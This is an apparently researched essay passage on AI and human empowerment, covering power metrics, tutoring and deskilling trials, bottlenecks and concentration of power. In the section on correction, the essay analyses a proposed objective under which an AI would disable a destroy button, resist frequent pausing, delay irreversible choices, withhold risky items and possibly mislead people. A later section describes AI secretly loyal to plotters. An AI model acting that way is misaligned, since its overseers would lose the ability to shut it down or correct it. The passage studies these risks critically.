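| Always pays into the pension | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always picks a wrong destination, following a fixed pattern | 2 bits | She can't attain any of the four goals |

Heitzig and Potham derived the formula from conditions that they think a measure of power should meet. For example, goals that a person cannot attain should add nothing, and her power in two unrelated parts of life should be added together. These conditions don't determine the value of ζ, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With four possible goals, someone who can attain any of them for certain has 2 bits, and someone who gets one at random, with no influence over which, has −2 bits.

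The value of ζ matters a good deal. With ζ = 2, a patient who can choose among four treatments, each with a 50% chance of achieving a different outcome, has no more power than a patient with one certain outcome and no choice. With ζ only slightly above 1, the first patient has almost one bit more power than the second.

Another condition is that all goals count equally, which brings back the problem of the tenth brand of washing powder. If buying that brand and casting a vote are each one goal, they add the same amount of power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen list of goals would distort the measure, and suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal. But someone still has to decide how finely to divide the world into states.

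To combine many people's power, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is over people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the AI favours those with the least power. Each person adds an amount to a total that the AI tries to keep small. With ξ = 1, someone with 0 bits adds 1, someone with 1 bit adds 1/2, and someone with 10 bits adds less than a thousandth. If two people have 1 bit each, the total is 1. If the AI takes away one person's last choice, that person alone adds 1, so no gain for the other can make up for it.

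This protection weakens as the number of people grows. For three people with 1 bit each, the total is 1.5. If the AI left one of them without a choice and raised the other two from two goals they were certain to reach to five, the total would fall to 1.4, which the AI would count as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham show that 2^ξ has to be at least k + 1 to protect one person's last bit against any gain to k others who also have one bit. Protecting it against eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33.

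An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), used ξ = 1 and included a small test. In a simulated grid, a locked door stood between a person and her goal. The robot wasn't told her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. An assistant can evidently be useful without guessing what someone wants, at least where one obstacle blocks many goals.

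### Whether such an AI would accept correction

Heitzig and Potham argue that corrigibility would follow from this objective without being built in separately. Ruth's agent has a reason to obey her, because she can attain more goals if it does. It also has a reason to make binding commitments, because she can plan better if she knows how it will react.

The agent also has a reason to check her instructions, because she sometimes gives the wrong one. Suppose she makes a mistake one time in ten, and each step of delay takes 1% off the value of success. If the agent obeys at once, her chance of getting what she wants, after this deduction, is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm first, the figure rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers the figure slightly, because it takes time and she may fail to confirm a correct instruction. The agent therefore asks once and then obeys.

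The argument is weaker for shutdown. A pause button gives Ruth one more thing to decide, which is worth a little, but she loses the agent's help while it is paused. If she pressed a button that destroyed the agent, she would lose its help for good. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the AI would usually keep the pause button working but disable the destroy button. Such an AI would be only partly corrigible.

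Even the pause button works only if the AI doesn't expect people to use it much. Suppose the agent's help is worth d bits to Ruth, and it expects to spend a share p of its time on pause. With ξ and a similar parameter for inequality over time both set to 1, and almost no discounting, the objective favours keeping the button when

p × (2^d − 1) < 1

If the agent's help is worth 1 bit, this holds unless the agent expects to be on pause all the time. At 3 bits, p has to be below one in seven, and at 10 bits, below about one in a thousand. In Heitzig and Potham's example, also with 10 bits at stake, the limit is about one in eleven. But their calculation uses a power law where the objective has an exponential, and the exponential makes the AI much less tolerant of interruption.

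On either calculation, the AI is least willing to let people pause it when they would pause it often, which is also when they are most likely to have found something wrong with it. An AI that overrated its own usefulness would be even less willing. As in the off-switch game, the AI's own estimates determine whether people can stop it.

The objective also allows for a kindly master, because it scores Ruth's power by what the agent will do, not by what it could do. Ruth counts as equally powerful whether the agent has no access to her accounts or could empty them but never would. So the objective measures her power to act, but not her freedom from domination. Heitzig and Potham reduce the problem by assuming that people take seriously any action the AI hasn't ruled out, which gives the AI a reason to rule actions out in advance. But such a commitment protects Ruth only if something besides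 the AI's good will enforces it.

### People the assistant does not serve

Heitzig and Potham's AI would help everyone, but most assistants work for one user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange its own work, even if the assistant has no information about them.

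Yang and colleagues call this bystander disempowerment and define it as

D = J(reference) − J(trained)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps counting for less. An assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero, meaning that the bystander's actions have less influence than they would with a reference assistant in the same place. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

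They also proved a theorem about when this happens. Some of the assistant's actions increase the user's empowerment but reduce the bystander's. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if it chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant would, and if the resulting losses exceed the bystander's gains from the rest of its behaviour. This is close to arithmetic, since losses larger than gains leave a net loss, but it locates the cause in the assistant's repeated choices and not only in how the world is laid out.

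To see how often the bystander loses influence, Yang and colleagues generated 400 small grids in which boxes could block the way, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained one version of each assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
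|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the harm depended heavily on its objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred the user's goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze him to prevent it. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander would move about, so it had less reason to stop him.

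These percentages are poor guides to how often real assistants harm bystanders. The grids measured five squares by five, and the program that generated them was designed to place boxes next to the user. The figures also measure how often the bystander lost influence, not how much he lost. They depend, too, on comparing the trained assistant with one that acts at random. In some grids the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left him there because the user never needed that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have freed him by luck, so leaving him there counts as disempowerment under the definition, though many people would call it a failure to help.

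An assistant can take bystanders into account, but it then helps its user less. In a further test, Yang and colleagues used 106 layouts in which an assistant working only for the user disempowered the bystander. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. People who choose their own assistants would have an obvious reason to prefer one that works only for them.

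### Confusing options, firm commitments and changing goals

An option that a person doesn't understand may be no use to her. Channel capacity ignores this problem, while individual power includes her mistakes, so a menu can become too long. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β (beta) measures how reliably she picks what she wants. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the AI would offer her 19 options. She would then pick the one she wanted only 53% of the time. With five options she would be right 83% of the time, but by the formula she would have less power, 1.8 bits instead of 2.4. Someone choosing a medicine would surely prefer the shorter menu. Raising ζ to 10 would cut it to two options, so designers who set ζ also decide how much confusion is acceptable.

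Many good choices leave people with fewer options. If Ruth has a child or lends her brother $8,000, she can do less with her time or money afterwards, and an assistant whose only goal was to preserve her options would try to stop her. Heitzig and Potham's objective also rewards attaining goals, so they expect the AI to obey in the end. But it would have a reason to delay anything irreversible, because she can change her mind until it is done. If a mortgage offer expires in two days, delaying her acceptance can have the same effect as refusing to help. The AI might still tie Odysseus to the mast, since an hour there protects all his later options, but it would have a reason to delay a nun's vow of obedience because she would give up options permanently.

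Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to withhold things people could hurt themselves with, unless it thinks they probably won't. That seems right for a lethal drug, but the same rule could apply to a climber's rope, which can also kill.

The measure is harder to manipulate than a user's approval. It covers all the goals Ruth might have, so an agent can't raise her score by persuading her to want whatever she already gets. This answers Sen's complaint that people who expect little learn to be satisfied with little. But the agent could reduce her autonomy by persuading her never to use her options, and her score wouldn't fall, because C is the chance that she would attain a goal if she pursued it, even if it would never occur to her to do so. The measure would count a wife with enough money to leave a violent husband as able to leave, even if, as in Kabeer's example, she can't imagine leaving.

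Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI with this objective might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs made it easier for everyone to reach their goals. They suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts. They also expect that an AI might gain more power than it gives people. For example, if it did research and shared the results, it might be the only one able to understand some of them.

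Finally, the AI's model of people may be wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guarantees apply to a real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate. If Ruth's agent underestimates how careful she is, it will offer her fewer choices than she can handle, and if it overestimates this, it will give her choices that she gets wrong. An underestimate can also become self-fulfilling, because an agent that predicts she won't understand pensions may never show her the alternatives, and then she won't learn about them.

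A proposal by Heitzig and Potham could help with this. The AI would assume that at every step there is a small chance it will break down, or even begin to work against people. This assumption gives it a reason not to make Ruth depend on it, and so to make sure she can still run her own accounts.

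## Trials of what people can do with AI and without it

The surest way to find out whether Ruth can still run her own accounts is to take the agent away for a while. Suppose she files a correct tax return every year because the agent prepares it. That doesn't show whether she could fill in the form herself, or whether she would notice if the agent claimed a deduction she isn't entitled to. Experiments in other settings likewise measure what people produce with AI, how skilled they are once it is taken away, and how well they judge its work. "AI improves performance" could refer to any of these, and an AI that improves one can worsen another.

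An experiment has to remove the AI to separate skill from output, because a student who understood the AI's explanation and one who copied its answer can hand in the same page. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes this problem among competitive programmers. On Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, someone who lets AI do the practice can produce the same work as someone who practises better because of it. International contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person help to distinguish the two. The experiment also needs a comparison group that never had the AI, since scores change over a term for many reasons. Judgement has to be tested differently, by showing people AI work that contains mistakes and counting how many they catch.

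### Practising with AI and taking the exam without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics. One group had an ordinary chatbot, another had a chatbot with guardrails that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only textbooks and notes. The practice took four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the one with guardrails by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot.

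The guardrails largely prevented this harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that students who had them did only about as well on the exam as students with only textbooks. A school that looked only at practice scores would have ranked the chatbot with guardrails first and textbooks last, but students with the ordinary chatbot did worst on the exam.

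Sometimes the gain from AI disappears when people work without it. In a course on mathematical proofs, 75 students got an AI chatbot earlier than 78 others. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that the early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework while only they had the chatbot, after adjusting for earlier marks. On a midterm exam without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

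Guardrails don't always help, either. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students study a textbook for an exam, with money at stake. Access to an AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations, a measure explained below, and students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read alone first. One possible reason is that students studying a text mostly need explanations, whereas students working on problems can ask for the answers and skip the work that the exam will test.

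### Three tutoring trials with different results

Three trials published in 2026 put AI tutors into ordinary classes. One found a clear gain, another a small gain and the third a large loss. Their results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half of the classes, chosen at random, were to use Google's model Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the aims of each lesson and wrote the first prompts. Students then worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teacher led a discussion of what they had learned. An outside firm ran the final test, and teachers were told not to use Gemini outside these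 lessons, so the scores should reflect what students could do unaided. The margin of error for the gain is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

Because the other classes carried on as usual, the result can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the tablets, pair work and carefully planned lessons that came with it. Gemini also helped strong students most. If the estimated relationship holds across the range, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student who started equally far below gained about 0.06.

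*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly chose grades whose weaker students would practise on Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises, during their daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and withheld answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without the AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, its founder, Sal Khan, prefers a figure of 0.14, which estimates the effect of a full year of active participation. Both figures measure the combined effect of the exercises and the tutor.

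Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but few used it to learn. The median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their course websites. In courses where only some sections had the assistant, it lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation recorded on the course website by 0.90. Across all courses, the drop in grades was 0.29, with weaker statistical support.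 The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

### What could explain the difference

Differences in use fit the first two trials. In Sierra Leone, 69% of the students in the Gemini classes reached the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for, and they gained a good deal. In Tennessee, students mostly ignored the tutor and gained about what the exercises alone would have given them. But at Maryland only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so just once, as Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out. If the assistant harmed only those who used it, and the same share used it in the courses behind the main result, their grades must have fallen by

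0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

which would take an average student to the bottom 1%. Nobody should believe that of a chatbot most of them barely touched.

Some of the loss may have come from students using other AI tools, since a link on the course website may have suggested that using AI was fine. The loss may also be due to chance, because there were only 30 instructors, and a few strict markers in one group could shift the average. Bartanen thinks one could reasonably dismiss the result. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, as saying that it had produced no "clear findings".

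The trials also measured different things. The final grades in the Maryland trial depend on each instructor's marking and may include coursework that students could do with any chatbot. If an instructor gives credit for online discussion, a student who posts less gets a lower grade even if they know just as much. The tests in Sierra Leone and Tennessee are better evidence of skill.

Teachers may matter more than the software. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would help their classes. Some built simulated clients for students to interview, and others built coaches that answered questions with questions. The study covered 7,200 students, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would start a term later.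 Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students. Attendance, other signs of engagement and course ratings didn't change noticeably.

| Trial | Who shaped the use of AI | How much students used it | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers, in planned lessons | 69% reached 12 hours | Outside maths test | +0.26 |
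| Tennessee | Mostly students, who could click for help | Median student: a third of practice days | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Maryland | Mostly students; few instructors changed the settings | 15% at least once | Course grades | −0.37 (−0.29 across all courses) |
| 19 universities | Instructors, who designed the tools | Uneven | Exams without AI | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Li and colleagues believe their results were better than those of earlier studies because instructors were in charge. That fits the table, but an instructor who builds an AI tool also has to think hard about what students find difficult, which might improve a course even without AI. Their study was too small to show which tools worked.

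Teachers can also use AI to do less. In a randomised trial described by FutureEd, students whose teachers got an AI teaching assistant felt less motivated, and the students of weaker teachers scored lower on final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the trial and co-authored the Turkish study, thinks some teachers use AI as a crutch, just as students do. So putting teachers in charge probably isn't enough unless they do some of the work.

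Adults also struggle to get children to use an AI tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools, where nearly half of the children left to work alone never opened it. Human tutors assigned to keep children engaged raised average use by only one to four minutes a week. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports higher use of a middle-school tutor called Goblins in Arizona, where half of 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week with it. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk to a cartoon of their own teacher. Students who used it that much scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students, but this may be because they were keener on maths.

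When students use an AI tutor, it can teach them about as well as a person can. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The two tutored groups made equivalent gains.

### Programmers and doctors at work

None of these trials tested whether students could spot an AI's mistakes. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) came closer to testing this. In the study, 52 mostly junior programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The assistant's users had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could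 be due to chance.

The gap was widest when programmers had to find and explain errors. Anthropic, which published the study, suggests this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The gap is worrying because programmers also need to find errors when they check an AI's code. But they took the quiz minutes after the task, so it didn't measure how well they would supervise an AI months later. They were also told to work as quickly as possible, which is normal under a deadline but unusual for people who want to learn.

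Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who let it write everything finished fastest and averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves were the next fastest and averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to work, so the more curious or more able ones may have asked better questions. Still, the results suggest that people can get help from an AI without giving up the skill.

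People may also lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctors continued to do some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI.

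If the fall reflects lost skill, then in about one patient in seventeen the doctors missed adenomas they would once have found. But the researchers compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may explain the fall. Critics noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after doctors started using AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The second group of patients may also have been healthier. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, though perhaps long enough to get used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen. A better test would give the AI to randomly chosen doctors for a year, then remove it and have all the doctors, including those who never had it, examine the same recordings.

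### Whether people and AI do better together

Losing skill may be worth it if people still improve on what the AI would do alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Against that benchmark, teams tended to do worse on decisions, such as whether a review was fake, and better when they created something, such as a text. They also tended to do better when the people were better than the AI, and worse when the AI was better.

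Shaw and Nave's puzzles, of which people alone solved 45.8%, show how this can happen. If the chatbot is right on a share r of the puzzles, it scores r alone, and people with access to it score

0.710 × r + 0.315 × (1 − r)

where 0.710 and 0.315 are the shares they solved when it was right and when it was wrong. When the chatbot is right half the time, this comes to 51%, slightly better than either the chatbot or the people alone. When it is right 90% of the time, the people with access reach 67% and would do better to copy every answer. They beat both only if r is between about 0.36 and 0.52, assuming that they trust a good chatbot no more than a bad one. Real users would probably learn to trust a better one more, which would raise their score but leave them with less to add.

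Newer trials rarely include the comparison that would settle this. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2025 trial in five British schools, in which human tutors checked messages drafted by Google's LearnLM before students saw them. Those students did at least as well as students whose tutors wrote every message. But no AI message went out unchecked, so the trial can't show whether the checking improved learning. In another trial, the share of students who mastered a topic rose by four percentage points when human tutors received AI suggestions during a session, and the least experienced tutors gained most. The weaker teachers with an AI assistant had the opposite result. The difference may be that a tutor in the middle of a conversation still has to listen to the student.

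Many people value AI because it lets them attempt things they couldn't do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond their reach. They would not have tried this work alone, so their unaided performance isn't a fair comparison. AI gives them more power to act, at least while they have it. But the paper adds that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so people who use it to enter a new field have to judge the work themselves, with little experience of what good work looks like.

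### Whether losing a skill means losing power

Satellite navigation (GPS) lets sailors find their position in fog and in daylight and reach harbours they would once have avoided, so few regret that they can't navigate by the stars. Software engineers may also be losing some skills while becoming able to do more. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) found that engineers who use AI learn fewer programming languages, or learn them less thoroughly, but get better at designing software and directing AI agents. Anthropic warns about lost skills, but even it expects that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less.

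Some arithmetic supports this view. Suppose a person succeeds at 60% of her tasks before she has an AI. With it she succeeds at 95%, but she gets out of practice, and would manage only 40% without it. If the AI is available for a share a of her tasks, she is better off overall when

0.95 × a + 0.40 × (1 − a) > 0.60

which holds once a exceeds about 0.36. An AI that works most days easily makes up for the lost skill.

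But the formula gives every task equal weight, and AI may fail just when people most need it. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the subject back in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could jam or hack GPS. Jamming would affect every ship in the area and would most likely happen during a war. The formula also leaves out bargaining power. If Ruth can no longer do her own accounts, the company that runs her agent can raise its price or change its terms, and she will probably accept.

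The comparison with GPS is weaker for skills that people need to check an AI. A sailor can check GPS against a lighthouse or the depth of the water without knowing how satellites work. A programmer often has to check an AI's code by finding errors in it, which is what Shen and Tamkin's participants did worst after using AI. The 95% in the formula may depend on such checking. If a programmer can no longer catch the AI's mistakes, she will succeed less often even on days when the AI works.

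Not everyone needs to keep every skill. Ruth could ask an accountant to check her agent's work once a year, just as a ship needs only one or two officers who can use a sextant. But if young accountants learn by letting AI prepare the returns, the people who can tell a good return from a bad one may retire without being replaced, even while the profession keeps producing good returns for years. Firms could have trainees prepare some returns by hand and test the trainees without AI, but they would pay for slower work now, and competitors could hire the trainees afterwards.

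## What limits empowerment when the AI works as intended

Even an AI that made no mistakes and left its users' skills intact could add less to what they can do than you would expect from its speed. Suppose Ruth lends her brother the $8,000 and he starts opening the café. Without AI, he spends ten weeks on the business plan, permits and insurance, and then a builder takes ten weeks to put in the kitchen, for a total of 20 weeks. With an AI agent, he finishes the paperwork ten times faster, in one week. The builder still needs ten weeks, so the café opens after 11 weeks, 55% of the original time.

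### The slowest step

The whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast, not ten times. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)

where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. For the café, f is 0.5 and s is 10, which gives 1 / 0.55. An agent that did the paperwork instantly would only bring the speed-up to 2. To open the café ten times as fast, Ruth's brother would need AI to speed up at least 90% of the work.

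Many scientists seem to have run into this limit. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. A scientist who finishes a 45-hour week's work in 38 hours, and spends the other seven on the same kind of work, produces about 18% more. But about 41% of the 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. If a lab can test ten hypotheses a month, and AI helps it think of fifteen, it will have 60 untested ones after a year.

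Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of scientists in which about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. James Zou, who builds automated laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that machines can run some chemistry experiments but that work with animals is much harder to automate. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. The survey drew on online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and people may misjudge how much time they save. A longer backlog of ideas to test isn't necessarily a loss, since a lab with more ideas can test the best of them.

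Scientists also choose which parts of their work to speed up. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's researchers analysed 207,049 Claude sessions and found that scientists use Claude most where it already performs well, rather than on the problems they call hardest.

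The formula assumes that the amount of slow work stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments are the slowest step, AI can compare earlier results with rival hypotheses to choose the next experiment better. Suppose experiments take half of a project's time, AI makes the other half ten times faster, and better choices let the lab skip half of its experiments. The project then takes 0.05 + 0.25 = 30% of the original time, a 3.3-fold speed-up. Some fields have no physical experiments to wait for. In mathematics, for example, a computer can check a proof against formal rules.

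Human control can become the slowest step. Suppose a person's review takes up 5% of the time spent on a job, and AI speeds up everything else. If the rest becomes ten times faster, the review takes up about a third of the new total, and if it becomes a hundred times faster, 84%. Dropping the review then looks like the obvious way to save time, but without it the person has less say in the results.

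### Access and take-up

The gain also depends on who uses AI and for what. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. The typical heavy user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as the typical user and applies the most advanced features to a wider range of tasks.

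That figure measures use, not benefit. A gardener may need little from a chatbot, and a heavy user may be redoing the same failed presentation. OpenAI also has an interest in the view that AI's usefulness grows directly with computing power, because it sells computing power. But if that view is right, the company's free version, which carries advertising, would give everyone some help, while people who could pay for more computing power would be able to do much more.

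Even free and equal access would leave differences in skill, which Sen would count among his conversion factors. In Sierra Leone, the strongest students gained most from an AI tutor, and in Tennessee, weaker students seldom asked theirs for help. But in Beacock and colleagues' interviews, the people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. The alternatives people have probably matter, since Angela had nobody else to advise her at midnight, while students who ignore the tutor still have a teacher.

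### When everyone gets the same advantage

Some things are valuable only because other people have less of them. In the 1970s, the economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods, and compared the people pursuing them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A place at the front of a queue is a positional good, and a strong job application is largely one too.

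Suppose 100 equally good applicants want one job, and each applicant's chance is the quality of her application divided by the total quality of all 100. AI makes an application three times as good. One applicant's chances are then:

| | The other 99 don't use AI | The other 99 use AI |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't use AI | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| She uses AI | 2.9% | 1.0% |

She does better with AI whatever the others do, and so does every other applicant. When they all use it, each applicant's chance is back to 1%, and each has paid for the AI. But now she needs it, because giving it up would cut her chance by two-thirds. If the job is worth $30,000 more to her than her next best option, she should be willing to pay about $200 for help with this one application, although she is no more likely to get the job than before AI existed. AI empowers her on a measure that looks only at what she could do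 with and without it today, but not when compared with the world before AI.

Most contests affect more than who wins. If AI helps job applicants describe their experience more clearly, employers may choose better and customers may get better service. But if AI makes every application equally polished, employers may find it harder to tell who can do the work.

AI can also change who wins. Imagine a dispute in which a landlord's case is three times as well prepared as his tenant's, because he has a lawyer and she doesn't. By the same rule, she has a 25% chance of winning. If AI brings both cases up to the lawyer's standard, her chance rises to 50%. If it triples the quality of whatever each side had before, the landlord is still three times as well prepared, and her chance stays at 25%. So giving everyone the same AI only sometimes makes their power more equal. People outside the contest may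 also lose, like the colleagues who can't get a meeting room because a manager's AI assistant has booked every room.

People may also need AI just to keep the power they already have when they deal with institutions. According to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a right for citizens to use AI systems when they deal with the state. If the tax office sends Ruth a long automated query every week, an AI agent that answers them all gives her no more power over her money than she had before, but without the agent she would have less.

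### The people who own the AI

The company that sells the AI gains from these contests no matter who wins. It also sets the price, decides what the AI refuses to do and chooses who gets the strongest version. A hundred million customers could each gain some power to act while the company gained power over all of them, because it could change their agents overnight.

SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in an August interview Altman again warned about power in the hands of a few companies. Altman and Pachocki believe a future in which many people hold power is also safer. According to the news site Tech2, OpenAI accepts that wider access won't achieve this unless more people also take part in governing AI. That seems right, since a customer who can only accept or refuse a product has little influence over the rules everyone lives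 under.

A small group could use AI to take control of a country, a danger that Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, examined in 2025. Plotters, like the rulers in Ball's argument, have needed many people's cooperation. AI systems that replaced those people could be openly loyal to one leader, or could appear to serve everyone while secretly serving whoever had trained them. A group might also have exclusive access to models that excel at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Like Ball's argument, this is a forecast, but it doesn't depend on the AI malfunctioning. The AI would do what the plotters intended and stay under their full control.

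Open-weight models are one possible counterweight. Their developers publish the numbers the models learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. Most major Chinese AI companies release such models. OpenAI had released two by August and Anthropic none, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* (2026). If Ruth's agent ran on one, no company could freeze it or raise its price. With such models available, someone planning to seize power would face opponents who also had AI.

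The main argument against open weights is that nobody can take them back once they are published. A developer who discovers that a model helps people make weapons can remove it from its website but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also train away the safeguards. Publishing the strongest models would therefore give individuals more control over their own AI but leave humanity less able to correct or stop AI in general. It would also bring us closer to the world Ball describes, in which any malicious individual could harm millions.

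The counterweight may be too weak anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a model six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader can, and one twelve months behind about a tenth as long. Whoever owns the data centres can also run a million copies while Ruth runs one. A weaker model is enough for Ruth to check a tax demand, but it might not be enough for her country to stop a coup.

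### Giving up capability for safety

AI companies sometimes hold back a working AI because they fear what it could do. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the most capable models endanger cybersecurity, and with it banks and critical infrastructure. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes further restraints he announced in November. Anthropic has paused model launches as a safety measure. It has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the state of the art in research on making later models more capable.

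These restraints have different effects on who holds power. When a company withholds a finished model from the public but keeps using it internally, it has access that its customers lack, so a safety measure can concentrate power. The 14-day wait mostly restrains Anthropic itself, and a delay in training makes both the company and its customers wait.

They also differ in how much time they gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

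| Restraint | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, for every new model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
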